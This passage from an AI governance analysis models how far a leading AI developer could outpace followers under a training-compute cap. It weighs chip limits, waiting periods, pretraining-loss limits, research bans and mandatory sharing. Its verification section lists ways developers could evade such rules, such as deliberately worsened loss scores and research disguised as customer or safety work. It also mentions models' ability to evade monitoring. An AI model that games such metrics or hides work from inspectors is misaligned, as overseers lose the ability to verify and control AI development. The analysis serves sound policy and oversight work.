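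Restrictions on Chinese companies may have their largest effect here. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for much of that access.

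If each new Moonshot model were still 64 days behind at launch, doubling the time between releases would raise the company's average lag from about five months to about eight. With less compute, the models would probably be further behind at launch too.

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. If the source is right, at least one major follower has relied on distillation enough for the leaders' countermeasures to slow it down, although the chip rule could cause the longer delay. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on a smaller existing model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Scarcity may have pushed Z.ai towards more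 efficient methods.

### What these lags would mean under a cap

All of these lags occurred while the leaders had much more compute than the followers. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A four-month lag therefore reflects smaller training runs as well as worse methods, and a per-run cap would remove the difference in run size.

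A follower could be ahead in training efficiency while its models are behind. Suppose it matches the leader's four-month-old model with a third of the training compute. Its efficiency is then three times what the leader's was four months ago. If the leader's efficiency triples each year, it has risen only 1.4-fold since, so the follower is now about twice as efficient as the leader. Something like this may have happened with DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as much.

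With equal training budgets, that follower would overtake the leader. This is probably the best evidence against Premise 4, but part of the follower's efficiency may come from distillation, which would no longer be possible if the leader withheld its models, or from training aimed at benchmarks, which raises scores without a real gain in capability.

A cap would also leave the leader's other advantages in place. The leader could move chips from large training runs to experiments and agents, while a follower under export controls would still be short of chips for both. The leader would also have more reason to keep its methods secret, because they would be its only advantage over a rival with the same training budget. But a follower that learned a new method could use it much sooner than it can today, because training runs would be shorter.

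The published lags also start from public release, which is the wrong date for this purpose. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A leader's researchers can use a new model before any customer does, and METR's assessment of Anthropic included unreleased models that were ahead of the public ones. Followers may have unreleased models too, but a company that releases its weights to win users has less reason to delay a release.

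Suppose a leader uses each model internally for three months before releasing it. A follower 93 days behind the public frontier is then about six months behind the leader. If the leader's efficiency grows ninefold a year, the leader is about 3 times as efficient as the follower, compared with the 1.7 times that the public lag implies. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, the public lag could fall to zero while the real lag grew.

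## A leader and a follower under the same cap: worked cases

The eventual gap between two capped developers depends on how fast the leader's research improves its methods, how fast the follower's own research improves its methods, and how fast the follower copies the leader. A simple equation can combine these three speeds, with round numbers meant as an illustration and not a forecast.

### The equation

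Let D be the natural logarithm of the efficiency ratio. D is 0 when the two developers are level, 0.55 when the leader is 1.7 times as efficient, and 1.10 when it is three times as efficient. Then

rate of change of D = gL − oF − mD

- gL is the growth rate of the leader's training efficiency. A rate of 1.10 means that efficiency triples each year, and 0.55 means that it grows 1.7-fold.
- oF is the growth the follower would get from its own research alone.
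- m is the yearly share of the gap that copying closes. The gap shrinks as the follower closes it, so an m of 1 closes 63% of a gap in a year, and half of it in about eight months.

A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so copying brings in more as D grows. Eventually it cancels the leader's speed advantage, and D settles at

D = (gL − oF)/m

From then on the follower improves exactly as fast as the leader, partly through its own research and partly by copying. A leader that is permanently faster at research therefore gets a larger lead, but the lead does not grow forever.

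Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an equation of the same form, with an index of capability in place of efficiency, to study pauses in AI development by two rival countries. The equation implies that slowing the leader also slows its followers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason to slow American companies, since Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. But if the leader's research becomes slower than the follower's own, the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

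*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found some evidence that developers improve faster in the categories of task where they are behind, using data that included LM Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. But it found no evidence that having a stronger rival improves a lagging developer's next model. Developers may catch up where they are weak simply because easy improvements remain there, in which case part of what looks like copying is the follower's own research.

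### Four cases

In the table's first case, the leader triples its efficiency each year and the follower's own research is half as fast. In the later cases, automation doubles some of these speeds. The lag in the last column is D divided by gL.

| What automation doubles | gL | oF | m | Efficiency ratio settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| The leader's research | 2.20 | 0.55 | 1 | 5.2 | 9 months |
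| Both developers' research | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1 | 3.0 | 6 months |
| Both developers' research, and copying | 2.20 | 1.10 | 2 | 1.7 | 3 months |

If nothing is done beyond the cap, the follower gets half of its progress from its own research and half from copying. Both train at the cap, so the leader's best model has 1.7 times the effective compute of the follower's.

**The leader's research.** The leader now improves ninefold a year. Its speed advantage triples, from 0.55 to 1.65, because the follower's own research has not changed. The ratio reaches about 3.5 after one year and 4.5 after two, then levels off near 5.2. This is the largest lead in the table, and it would require the leader to automate its research while the follower can't.

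**Both developers' research.** Automation helps both developers equally, but the ratio still rises from 1.7 to 3.0 because the difference between their research speeds doubles while copying gets no faster. The lag stays at six months, so anyone tracking only the lag would miss the change.

**Research and copying.** If agents also make the follower twice as fast at reproducing the leader's methods, the lag falls to three months and the ratio returns to 1.7. Another doubling of all three speeds would require a lag of six weeks, which may not be possible.

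### When the lead keeps growing

The lead D grows whenever gL − oF exceeds mD. Because mD increases with the lead, a fixed speed advantage can't keep the lead growing. For that, either the leader must keep accelerating relative to the follower's own research, or copying must keep getting weaker.

This condition is hard to meet if copying works reasonably well. If m is 1, the efficiency ratio can double every year only if the leader's yearly growth factor also doubles every year. A leader that improves threefold this year must improve sixfold next year, 12-fold the year after and 24-fold the year after that, while the follower's own research stays at the same speed.

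A lead could produce this acceleration by itself if being ahead speeds up the leader's research. If the speed advantage rises by *s* for each unit of D, the lead grows without limit when *s* is greater than m and levels off when *s* is smaller.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models competition between two economies with advanced AI, and its equation for their technology gap includes a term like *s* − m. The term ranges from −0.30, where copying dominates, to 0.50, where the lead reinforces itself. The economies diverge in about 80% of the simulations. The simulations draw values evenly from that range, so the lead reinforces itself from the start in five-eighths of them. The 80% figure therefore reflects the chosen ranges and is not an estimate of how likely divergence is.

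The upper value is also doubtful. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays exclusive to the leader. These assumptions give about 0.5 a year. This is a steady speed advantage, so it belongs in gL − oF, but Sytsma multiplies the gap by it, which turns a finite lead into an unlimited one. With m = 1, a steady advantage of 0.5 would raise the efficiency ratio by a factor of only 1.6.

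Sytsma notes that if catch-up gets stronger as the gap widens, even a self-reinforcing lead ends up finite, though very large. That limit may make little practical difference to a government that wants to prevent one actor from dominating.

### Research that speeds itself up

The returns to research, r, mostly reflect how hard the research is, so they should be similar for both developers. But a developer gets the feedback from better models only if its agents do the research.

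**r above 1 for the leader alone.** If the ratio starts at 3.0, as in the third row of the table, and only the leader's growth accelerates, with an r of 1.2 and the same exponents as in the earlier growth examples, the ratio reaches 3.7 after one year, 7 after two and 27 after three. These figures assume r stays at 1.2, but r falls as the leader approaches the limit of what the cap allows. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the acceleration ends once efficiency has risen about 46-fold. The leader here would reach that point in about a year and a half, when the ratio would still be below 5.

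If both developers automate their research, the feedback is much weaker, because the follower's agents improve too. With an r of 1.2 for both, *s* is about a tenth of the growth rate, so at ninefold progress a year it is about 0.22, well below an m of 1. Efficiency would have to grow around 22,000-fold a year for the lead to sustain its own growth. Without copying, a head start grows whenever r is above 1, but even moderate copying makes the threshold far higher.

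Current AI systems probably can't make AI progress accelerate on their own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that, with no growth in compute or human labour, progress accelerates if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, although the figure seems to be rising. The calculation relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be far too high.

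**A temporary spurt.** AI may also speed up only some parts of model training. Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute needed to train a model. Reducing the compute for one of them to almost nothing only halves the total, and further progress then depends on the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts and describes them as likely because agents are better at work that is easy to check. If the leader in the first row doubles its speed for one year and then returns to its old speed, the ratio rises from 1.7 to 3.5 and falls to 2.2 a year later.

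**If r is below 1 for both developers**, progress slows for both, which reduces the difference between their speeds. With the third row's starting values but an r of 0.7, the two growth rates fall to about 55% of their initial levels by the time efficiency has risen tenfold, and the ratio is moving toward 1.8 instead of 3.0. After a hundredfold rise, it is moving toward about 1.4. The actual ratio falls somewhat later because the follower needs time to close the gap. The leader also works on harder problems than the follower, which narrows the gap a little more.

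**A ceiling that the leader reaches first.** Once the leader can't improve any further, gL is zero and the follower draws level after

catch-up time = ln(1 + mD/oF)/m

From the third row, this takes about eight months, although the lag was only six. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so the follower has to finish mostly through its own research. If that research is a tenth as fast, catching up takes 2.4 years, or longer if the research also slows near the ceiling.

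Gan's calculations suggest that when the leader halts, the follower's research and its copying matter about equally. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either the research or the copying by 10% delays the follower by about 0.6 months.

### Access to the leader's models and to chips

The next cases all keep gL at 2.20 and assume that a follower with the same agents and chips as the leader would do research just as fast. In the first three, the follower has as many agents and chips as the leader but worse models, as in the earlier example of renting. An agent based on the follower's own model does a tenth as much work as one based on the leader's best model, and an agent based on the leader's public model does half as much. Greenblatt's formula then gives the follower's research speed.

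| Follower's situation | oF | m | Efficiency ratio settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents the leader's public model | 1.50 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Uses its own model, but can still distil | 0.62 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Leader stops releasing models | 0.62 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Equally good agents, a tenth of the inference compute | 1.17 | 1 | 2.8 |
| The same, and copying slows as much as research | 1.17 | 0.53 | 7.0 |

**Renting the leader's model** keeps the ratio at 2.0, because the follower does research with agents nearly as good as the leader's. The follower's research also speeds up whenever the leader releases a better model. But the ratio still rises from 2.0 to 4.0 if both developers' research becomes twice as fast again and copying does not.

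**If the leader stops releasing models**, the follower has only its own, weaker agents and nothing new to distil. The table's figures rest on a guess that losing distillation halves m. The ratio would eventually rise from 2.0 to 24, but it would be only about 5 after one year and 10 after two, because weaker copying also makes the gap take longer to settle. That delay gives other governments some time to notice, though the leader's public models would no longer show how far ahead it was.

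Staff moves, publications and rediscovery would continue, so m would not fall to zero. Fogelson and colleagues argue that capabilities still converge in the long run as long as some progress is shared, and in the equation here, any m above zero does keep the lead finite. But if m fell to 0.1, the ratio would take decades to settle, at about seven million. Long before then, one of the developers would have reached a ceiling or the cap would have changed.

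**A follower with a tenth of the inference compute** does research about half as fast as the leader (1.17 against 2.20), if it has equally good agents and as many chips for experiments. The difference is this small because extra agents bring diminishing returns. A follower that also had only a tenth of the chips for experiments would do worse. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so this follower would have about a third of the leader's speed, and the ratio would settle at 4.5.

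The bigger risk is that a shortage of agents also slows copying, because followers need agents to reconstruct the leader's methods and run tests. If copying slows by the same proportion as research, the ratio rises from 2.8 to 7.0.

### Which speed matters most

Small changes in the leader's own growth rate, gL, affect D the most. In the first row of the first table, raising gL by 10% increases D by 20%, whereas cutting m by 10% increases D by 11%. But m is the most important unknown for predicting how large a lead will become, because nobody knows m even to within a factor of several, and a leader can reduce it quickly by withholding its models. The table shows how the ratio depends on m for the speed advantages in the first two rows.

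| m | Time for copying alone to halve the gap | Ratio with an advantage of 0.55 | Ratio with an advantage of 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 6.3 | 245 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 3.0 | 27 |
| 1 | 8 months | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The estimates of m are indirect. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The difference between the two figures indicates how much China relies on copying. With a six-month lead, the catch-up formula implies that about 80% of China's progress comes from copying and that m is about 1.6. With a four-month lead, m is about 2.8, and with an eight-month lead, it is 0.9. Gan's more detailed version, in which progress accelerates, puts m at 10.6% of the gap a month, or about 1.3 a year.

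All these numbers come from the same guess about a halt that has never happened. They also measure the gap in capability, which partly reflects China's smaller supply of compute.

Sytsma uses much lower values of m, centred on about 0.15, from studies of how fast the results of ordinary research and development become obsolete. That rate seems too slow for AI. With a speed advantage of 0.55 and an m of 0.15, the follower would be more than three years behind, but the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. The low values would fit this shorter gap only if followers' own research were almost as fast as the leader's.

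How much the follower relies on copying also changes the results. Suppose m is 1.6 and copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress. The ratio still starts at 1.7, but if automation doubles only the leader's research, it settles at 3.5 instead of 5.2, because the leader's extra discoveries give this follower more to copy. This follower would also fall behind faster if copying stopped completely. The ratio would grow 2.4-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the follower in the first row.

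The data on gL are better, although they describe the whole field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of threefold, 3.5-fold and tenfold progress a year, which correspond to growth rates of 1.10, 1.25 and 2.30. For pretraining alone, it cites an estimate of 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. None of these estimates measures how fast the leader would improve with its training runs held at a fixed size.

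Nobody has measured oF directly, because a follower's progress mixes its own discoveries with copied ones. If a leader suddenly blocked access to its models and the follower's progress slowed, the size of the slowdown would indicate how much distillation had contributed. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be an early example of this, although the new chip rule makes it hard to interpret.

### What the equation leaves out

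**Sudden discoveries.** The equation models progress as smooth, but much of the past gain came from a few inventions. Suppose the leader in the first row finds a method that makes training five times as efficient. The ratio immediately jumps from 1.7 to 8.7, then falls to about 3.1 after a year if m is 1. If the method takes the leader past a dangerous threshold, this temporary peak could matter more than the ratio's eventual level. However, m may be higher for large inventions than for small refinements.

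**Several followers.** Followers can learn from one another as well as from the leader. A follower that publishes its methods raises m for all the others, so a single open developer could keep the group from falling far behind. A follower could also make the next big discovery and become the leader. Raman and colleagues find that the frontier has become more crowded, while developers have kept distinct strengths. The leader in coding agents may therefore not be the leader in writing or mathematics, and a single efficiency ratio does not show this. Under a cap, the lead in automated research would probably matter most.

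**Theft of a whole model.** Stolen weights would raise oF for a while without immediately changing D, because they give the follower the leader's research agents but not its methods. Stolen training code could bring D close to zero. If the follower stole all the methods of the leader in the second row, but that leader kept its faster research, the ratio would return to 2.8 within a year. A follower relying on theft alone would therefore have to keep stealing to stay level.

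## Rules that would narrow or widen the lead

A rule can slow AI research without narrowing the lead if it also slows copying. In the earlier case, both developers automate their research, the leader's research is twice as fast as the follower's, and the efficiency ratio settles at 3.0. If a rule halves the speed of both developers' research and the follower copies as fast as before, the ratio falls to 1.7. But copying the leader's methods may require the same chips and agents as research. If copying also slows by half, the ratio stays at 3.0 and the lag doubles from six months to a year.

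The table gives rough effects for rules that apply to everyone and that everyone obeys.

| Rule | Premise it attacks | Effect on overall speed | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limit on each actor's chips or operations | 1 | Much slower | Narrower |
| Limit on the share of compute used for research | 1 | Slower | Narrower, unless copying slows too |
| Training cap that falls over time | None (it offsets the gains) | New models improve more slowly | Efficiency ratio unchanged |
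| Ban on research into training methods | 2 and 3 | Much slower | Narrower if copying stays legal, otherwise frozen |
| Waiting period before a new model may do research | 2 | Slightly slower | Slightly narrower |
| Limit on pretraining loss | 3, for pretraining only | Slower | Narrower between models, not between methods |
| Mandatory sharing of methods | 4 | Followers faster, leader perhaps slower | Narrower |

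### Limits on chips and operations

Limits on hardware or total operations attack Premise 1, because experiments and inference count towards them as well as training. Let *C* be the compute a developer may use for research, split in fixed proportions between agents and experiments. If AI does all the labour, Greenblatt's formula with the parallel penalty of 0.5 gives

rate of software progress ∝ (*C*^0.5)^0.55 × *C*^0.45 = *C*^0.725

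If a treaty allowed each actor 5,000 H100s, a leader with 100,000 would keep about 11% of its research speed, so a ninefold yearly gain in efficiency would become 1.3-fold. A follower that had only 5,000 chips would lose nothing. The leader would still have better models and methods, but the follower could copy those. The limit would do a great deal to stop the lead from growing, so the actors with the most chips would be the least likely to sign. It would have to apply jointly to all companies under common ownership, or a leader could split itself into twenty companies.

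A limit on the share of compute used for research preserves the leader's advantage in chips. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies use at most 15% of their compute for research that improves capabilities. The 15% would cover experiments, data generation, training more capable models and the inference that supports this work. In their example, a company starts at 64%. By the formula above, cutting that share to 15% would slow its research to about 35% of its previous speed, and a ninefold yearly gain would become about 2.2-fold. The efficiency ratio would fall from 3.0 to 1.5 if copying continued at the same speed, but would stay at 3.0 if copying slowed in proportion. A share limit could also be harder on a small follower, which may not have enough customers to occupy the other 85% of its chips.

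Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

An earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research. This would leave 5% for improving capabilities. The customer requirement might help followers, because a leader that has to sell so much inference has a reason to offer good models, and a follower that can rent them stays much closer to the leader. But the rule wouldn't require the leader to sell its best model. It also needs a ban on buying AI-generated data, because otherwise a company could have a customer use some of the 70%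 to generate training data and sell it back.

**Limits on running models** would undermine Premise 2 as well as Premise 1. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one, which is the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. One of the agents in the earlier example uses about 10^13 operations a second, so the limit would allow ten million of them. It might stop a single enormous system, but would hardly affect a large team of ordinary research agents. Holding a company to 10,000 such agents would require a combined limit of 10^17 operations a second.

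Even a tight limit on inference would not restrict experiments. If it cut the number of agents the leader could run to a tenth, the leader's research would still proceed at a little over half its previous speed, because extra agents bring diminishing returns. The limit would narrow the gap only if it restricted the leader more than the follower, which is likely when the leader has far more chips.

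### Caps that fall as methods improve

LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any training compute threshold include a mechanism for updating it. A falling cap leaves all four premises in place. Leaders can keep improving their methods, and governments offset the resulting gain in capability by lowering the cap.

To lower the cap enough to offset efficiency gains, regulators have to know how fast the leader's efficiency is rising, which the leader may want to keep secret. If they assume threefold a year and the truth is ninefold, the effective compute of the leader's best permitted model still triples every year. Looking only at pretraining would also mislead them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the stages of training yield different amounts of capability for the same compute, and that reasoning training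 probably yields more at present. A developer can therefore gain capability by moving operations between stages. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws in several jurisdictions largely assumed that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

A cap that falls fast enough to restrain the leader may be intolerable for followers. Suppose the cap falls ninefold a year and the leader's efficiency rises ninefold, so the effective compute of its best permitted new model stays the same. If a follower's efficiency rises only threefold, its best permitted new model has a third of the effective compute of the previous year's. That decline gives the follower a strong reason to leave the agreement.

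A leader can also keep distilling from a large model it trained legally before a cut, unless the rule forbids that too. Enforcement gets harder as the cap falls. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about a month at 40% of their rated speed. After two annual ninefold cuts, about 120 H100s could do the largest permitted run in the same time, and many more organisations could break the rule without anyone noticing.

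### Bans on algorithmic research

Governments could instead ban the research itself. *We're not ready*, a 2023 essay, describes an ideal global pause on algorithmic innovations as well as on larger models and training hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, went further and drafted a treaty. The version it published in November 2025 restricts research into more efficient training and into spreading training over scattered hardware. It also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires monitoring of runs above 10^22, and obliges owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

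If such a ban worked, it would defeat both Premise 2 and Premise 3. The gap would then depend on whether followers could still adopt the leader's existing methods. If they could, copying at the rate in most of the earlier examples would halve the gap (measured in doublings) every eight months. Otherwise, the gap would stay at its current size. In practice, it is hard to allow copying while banning new research, because a follower has to run experiments to reproduce a secret method, and those look just like new research to an inspector.

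The main problem for a ban is that past discoveries took little compute. Sixteen H100s, which would not need registration under the draft, could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in under two hours. Barnett's survey suggests that a small group could find plenty of useful methods. The group couldn't legally use them to train a large model, but it could save or sell them. The more completely everyone else stops, the more a secret researcher gains. If honest developers made no progress and a cheat improved by only 1.3-fold a year, the cheat would be almost four times as efficient as them after five years.

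### Waiting periods

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

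The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the wait might lengthen over time.

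A waiting period attacks Premise 2 by making the leader do research with an older model. Its effect can be estimated by assuming that an agent's work rises in proportion to the training efficiency behind its model. If *g* is the leader's growth rate without the rule and *W* the waiting period in years, Greenblatt's exponent for labour gives

new growth rate = *g* × *e*^(−0.55 × new growth rate × *W*)

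The table applies this to a leader that would otherwise improve ninefold a year. As before, the follower's own research is half as fast, and copying closes the gap at the same rate throughout.

| Waiting period | Leader's yearly gain | Efficiency ratio if the rule applies to both | Ratio if it applies only to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0x | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 8.2x | 2.9 | 2.7 |
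| 60 days | 6.4x | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 90 days | 5.7x | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 9 months | 3.6x | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The nine-month row corresponds to an older suggestion by the AI Futures Project to let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months ago. By then, the leader may already have released the model to the public. Followers could then rent the same research agents the leader uses, and the leader's remaining advantage would be its chips and methods. A short wait helps followers much less, because the leader can keep the model to itself until the wait is over.

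The faster progress is, the more a given wait slows it. If the leader would otherwise improve only threefold a year, a 90-day wait lowers that to 2.6-fold. AI Futures Project regards this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to slow progress only slightly.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) likes the idea but wants a longer wait. His model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks adds only two or three days of delay, because the company's research continues in the meantime. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

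Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that the world is six Claude generations away from an AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that AI by 84 days in total, and only if no progress happens during the waits. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and rivals.

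Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

Under a training cap, a waiting period would matter more than these estimates suggest. A company with enough chips could train its best permitted model in days, so a 60-day wait would be by far the longest step in the research cycle.

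But short training runs also make the rule easier to evade. A leader that improves ninefold a year and retrains every week gains about 4% with each new model, so no single model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. The nine-month proposal sets a minimum age for all research models, so no one has to decide which improvements are significant.

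### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki suggests that developers commit not to cross shared limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

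A loss limit, unlike a cap on compute, accounts for better methods. In a personal comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR staff member prefers it to a compute measure for that reason, but is not sure it is the right metric for a slowdown.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with three objections, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes in detail.

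- Loss does not register reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- Companies can game it. A developer could adjust its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model is no weaker, at almost no cost.
- It would push effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the risk of models departing from human intentions may be greater. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

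Larsen and colleagues illustrate the second objection with a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might have more trouble with a developer that switches to a different training objective for plausible reasons and reports a worse loss as a result. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability its developer has hidden.

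Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work together with Amodei's waiting period.

A loss limit would affect the gap like the ceiling in the earlier examples. The leader reaches it first and has to stop, and the follower's pretrained models eventually catch up. The leader can still use its better methods to reach the limit with a smaller model. By the earlier arithmetic, a leader four times as efficient as the follower could reach the same loss with a model half the size, and so run twice as many research agents on the same chips. The leader could also pull ahead in reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

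The gap between the leader's and the follower's methods can grow unnoticed while their models remain equally good. Suppose the limit holds for a year, during which the leader's methods improve ninefold and the follower's threefold. As soon as governments raise the limit, the leader can use an advantage three times as large as before. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks that theft of these methods could abruptly end the slowdown, and would rather limit research directly. Larsen and colleagues also want a limit on algorithmic progress, but they support Pachocki's proposal even without one, because it provides more time now and governments could raise its limit gradually.

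### Sharing the leader's methods

Mandatory sharing would weaken Premise 4 by speeding up copying. If it quadrupled the rate of copying in the case that opened this section, the efficiency ratio would fall from 3.0 to 1.3 and the lag from six months to about six weeks.

The followers' gain also creates risks. In the earlier example of a model that can help design a biological weapon, followers would reach that ability six weeks after the leader, which leaves governments very little time to prepare. If the leader has to publish its methods, there could be many followers, since a training run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million. The cap may need to be far lower if hundreds of groups have the best methods than if three companies do.

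Sharing might also slow the leader, which would have less to gain from research that its rivals receive free. AI Futures Project deliberately uses this effect in its rule for safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to work on capabilities would pay for all of the research itself and then have to publish the results for its competitors. But with too much openness, companies might keep their best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, and they would then learn less about their real models from the safety research. AI Futures Project would start with a published share of about 5% of compute, allow some redactions with auditors' approval, and raise the share later.

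Governments could limit the spread of methods by sharing them only among developers that submit to inspection. Or they could require the leader to rent its models to followers without revealing how it made them. Followers would have good research agents, and the leader could log their use and cut off anyone who tried to build a weapon. But followers would depend on a rival that could read their research plans, which few governments would accept for their own laboratories.

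American policy is moving in the opposite direction. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. He also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on these controls, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Having fewer chips slows research and copying in China, so the controls widen the lead of American companies, which is part of their purpose for Amodei. That wider lead would give the Chinese government a strong reason to refuse a training cap, and the United States may have to offer access to chips or methods in return for its agreement.

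### What inspectors could observe

A large training run is hard to hide because it usually takes thousands of closely connected chips. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran together can calculate an upper limit on the size of the run without learning anything about the model.

Limits on automated research are harder to verify because they depend on the purpose of the work. An agent that edits a training script puts about the same load on a chip as one that edits a customer's web page. Experiments can be small and scattered. The result may be a list of twenty changed settings, which a researcher could memorise.

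| Rule | What inspectors have to establish | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Size of each run | Splitting a run between sites |
| Hardware limit | Number of chips an actor controls | Hidden or rented chips |
| Limit on research share | Purpose of each job | Labelling research as customer service or safety work |
| Waiting period | Which model did which work, and when | Many small updates |
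| Loss limit | How well a model can really predict text | Deliberately worse scores |
| Research ban | Whether anyone has found a better method | Small experiments outside registered sites |

Dean and Larsen give the most detailed plan for checking what companies do with their chips. For every job, a company would log the user, chip type, chip-hours, model, data, and whether the output feeds into training. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the boundary between the two categories precisely, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute classed as not improving capabilities.

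A company could still benefit from modest cheating. If it were limited to using 15% of its compute for research and hid another 5% among its safety or customer work, it would do research about 23% faster, by the formula for research compute. If only the leader did this, its lead would grow even though the published figures showed every company keeping to the same limit.

Chan and colleagues list other signs that inspectors could follow, such as the number of human researchers, the share of research spending that goes to compute and equipment rather than staff, and the permissions a company gives its AI systems. If research output rises while the number of researchers falls, AI is probably doing more of the work. They recommend that governments develop ways to receive some of these figures in confidence, since companies may not want to publish them.

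Agents are in one respect easier to inspect than people, because they leave extensive logs of their work and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But they produce far more code and experiments than people can review, and Chan and colleagues warn that the agents' results may be harder to understand. Inspectors would probably have to rely on other AI systems to search the logs.

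They would also need to know that the logs are complete. In his September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. AI Futures Project suggests also interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a discovery came from unrecorded work. These measures suit private companies in countries with independent courts, but they would be much harder to apply to military laboratories, which an agreement between rival states would also have to cover.
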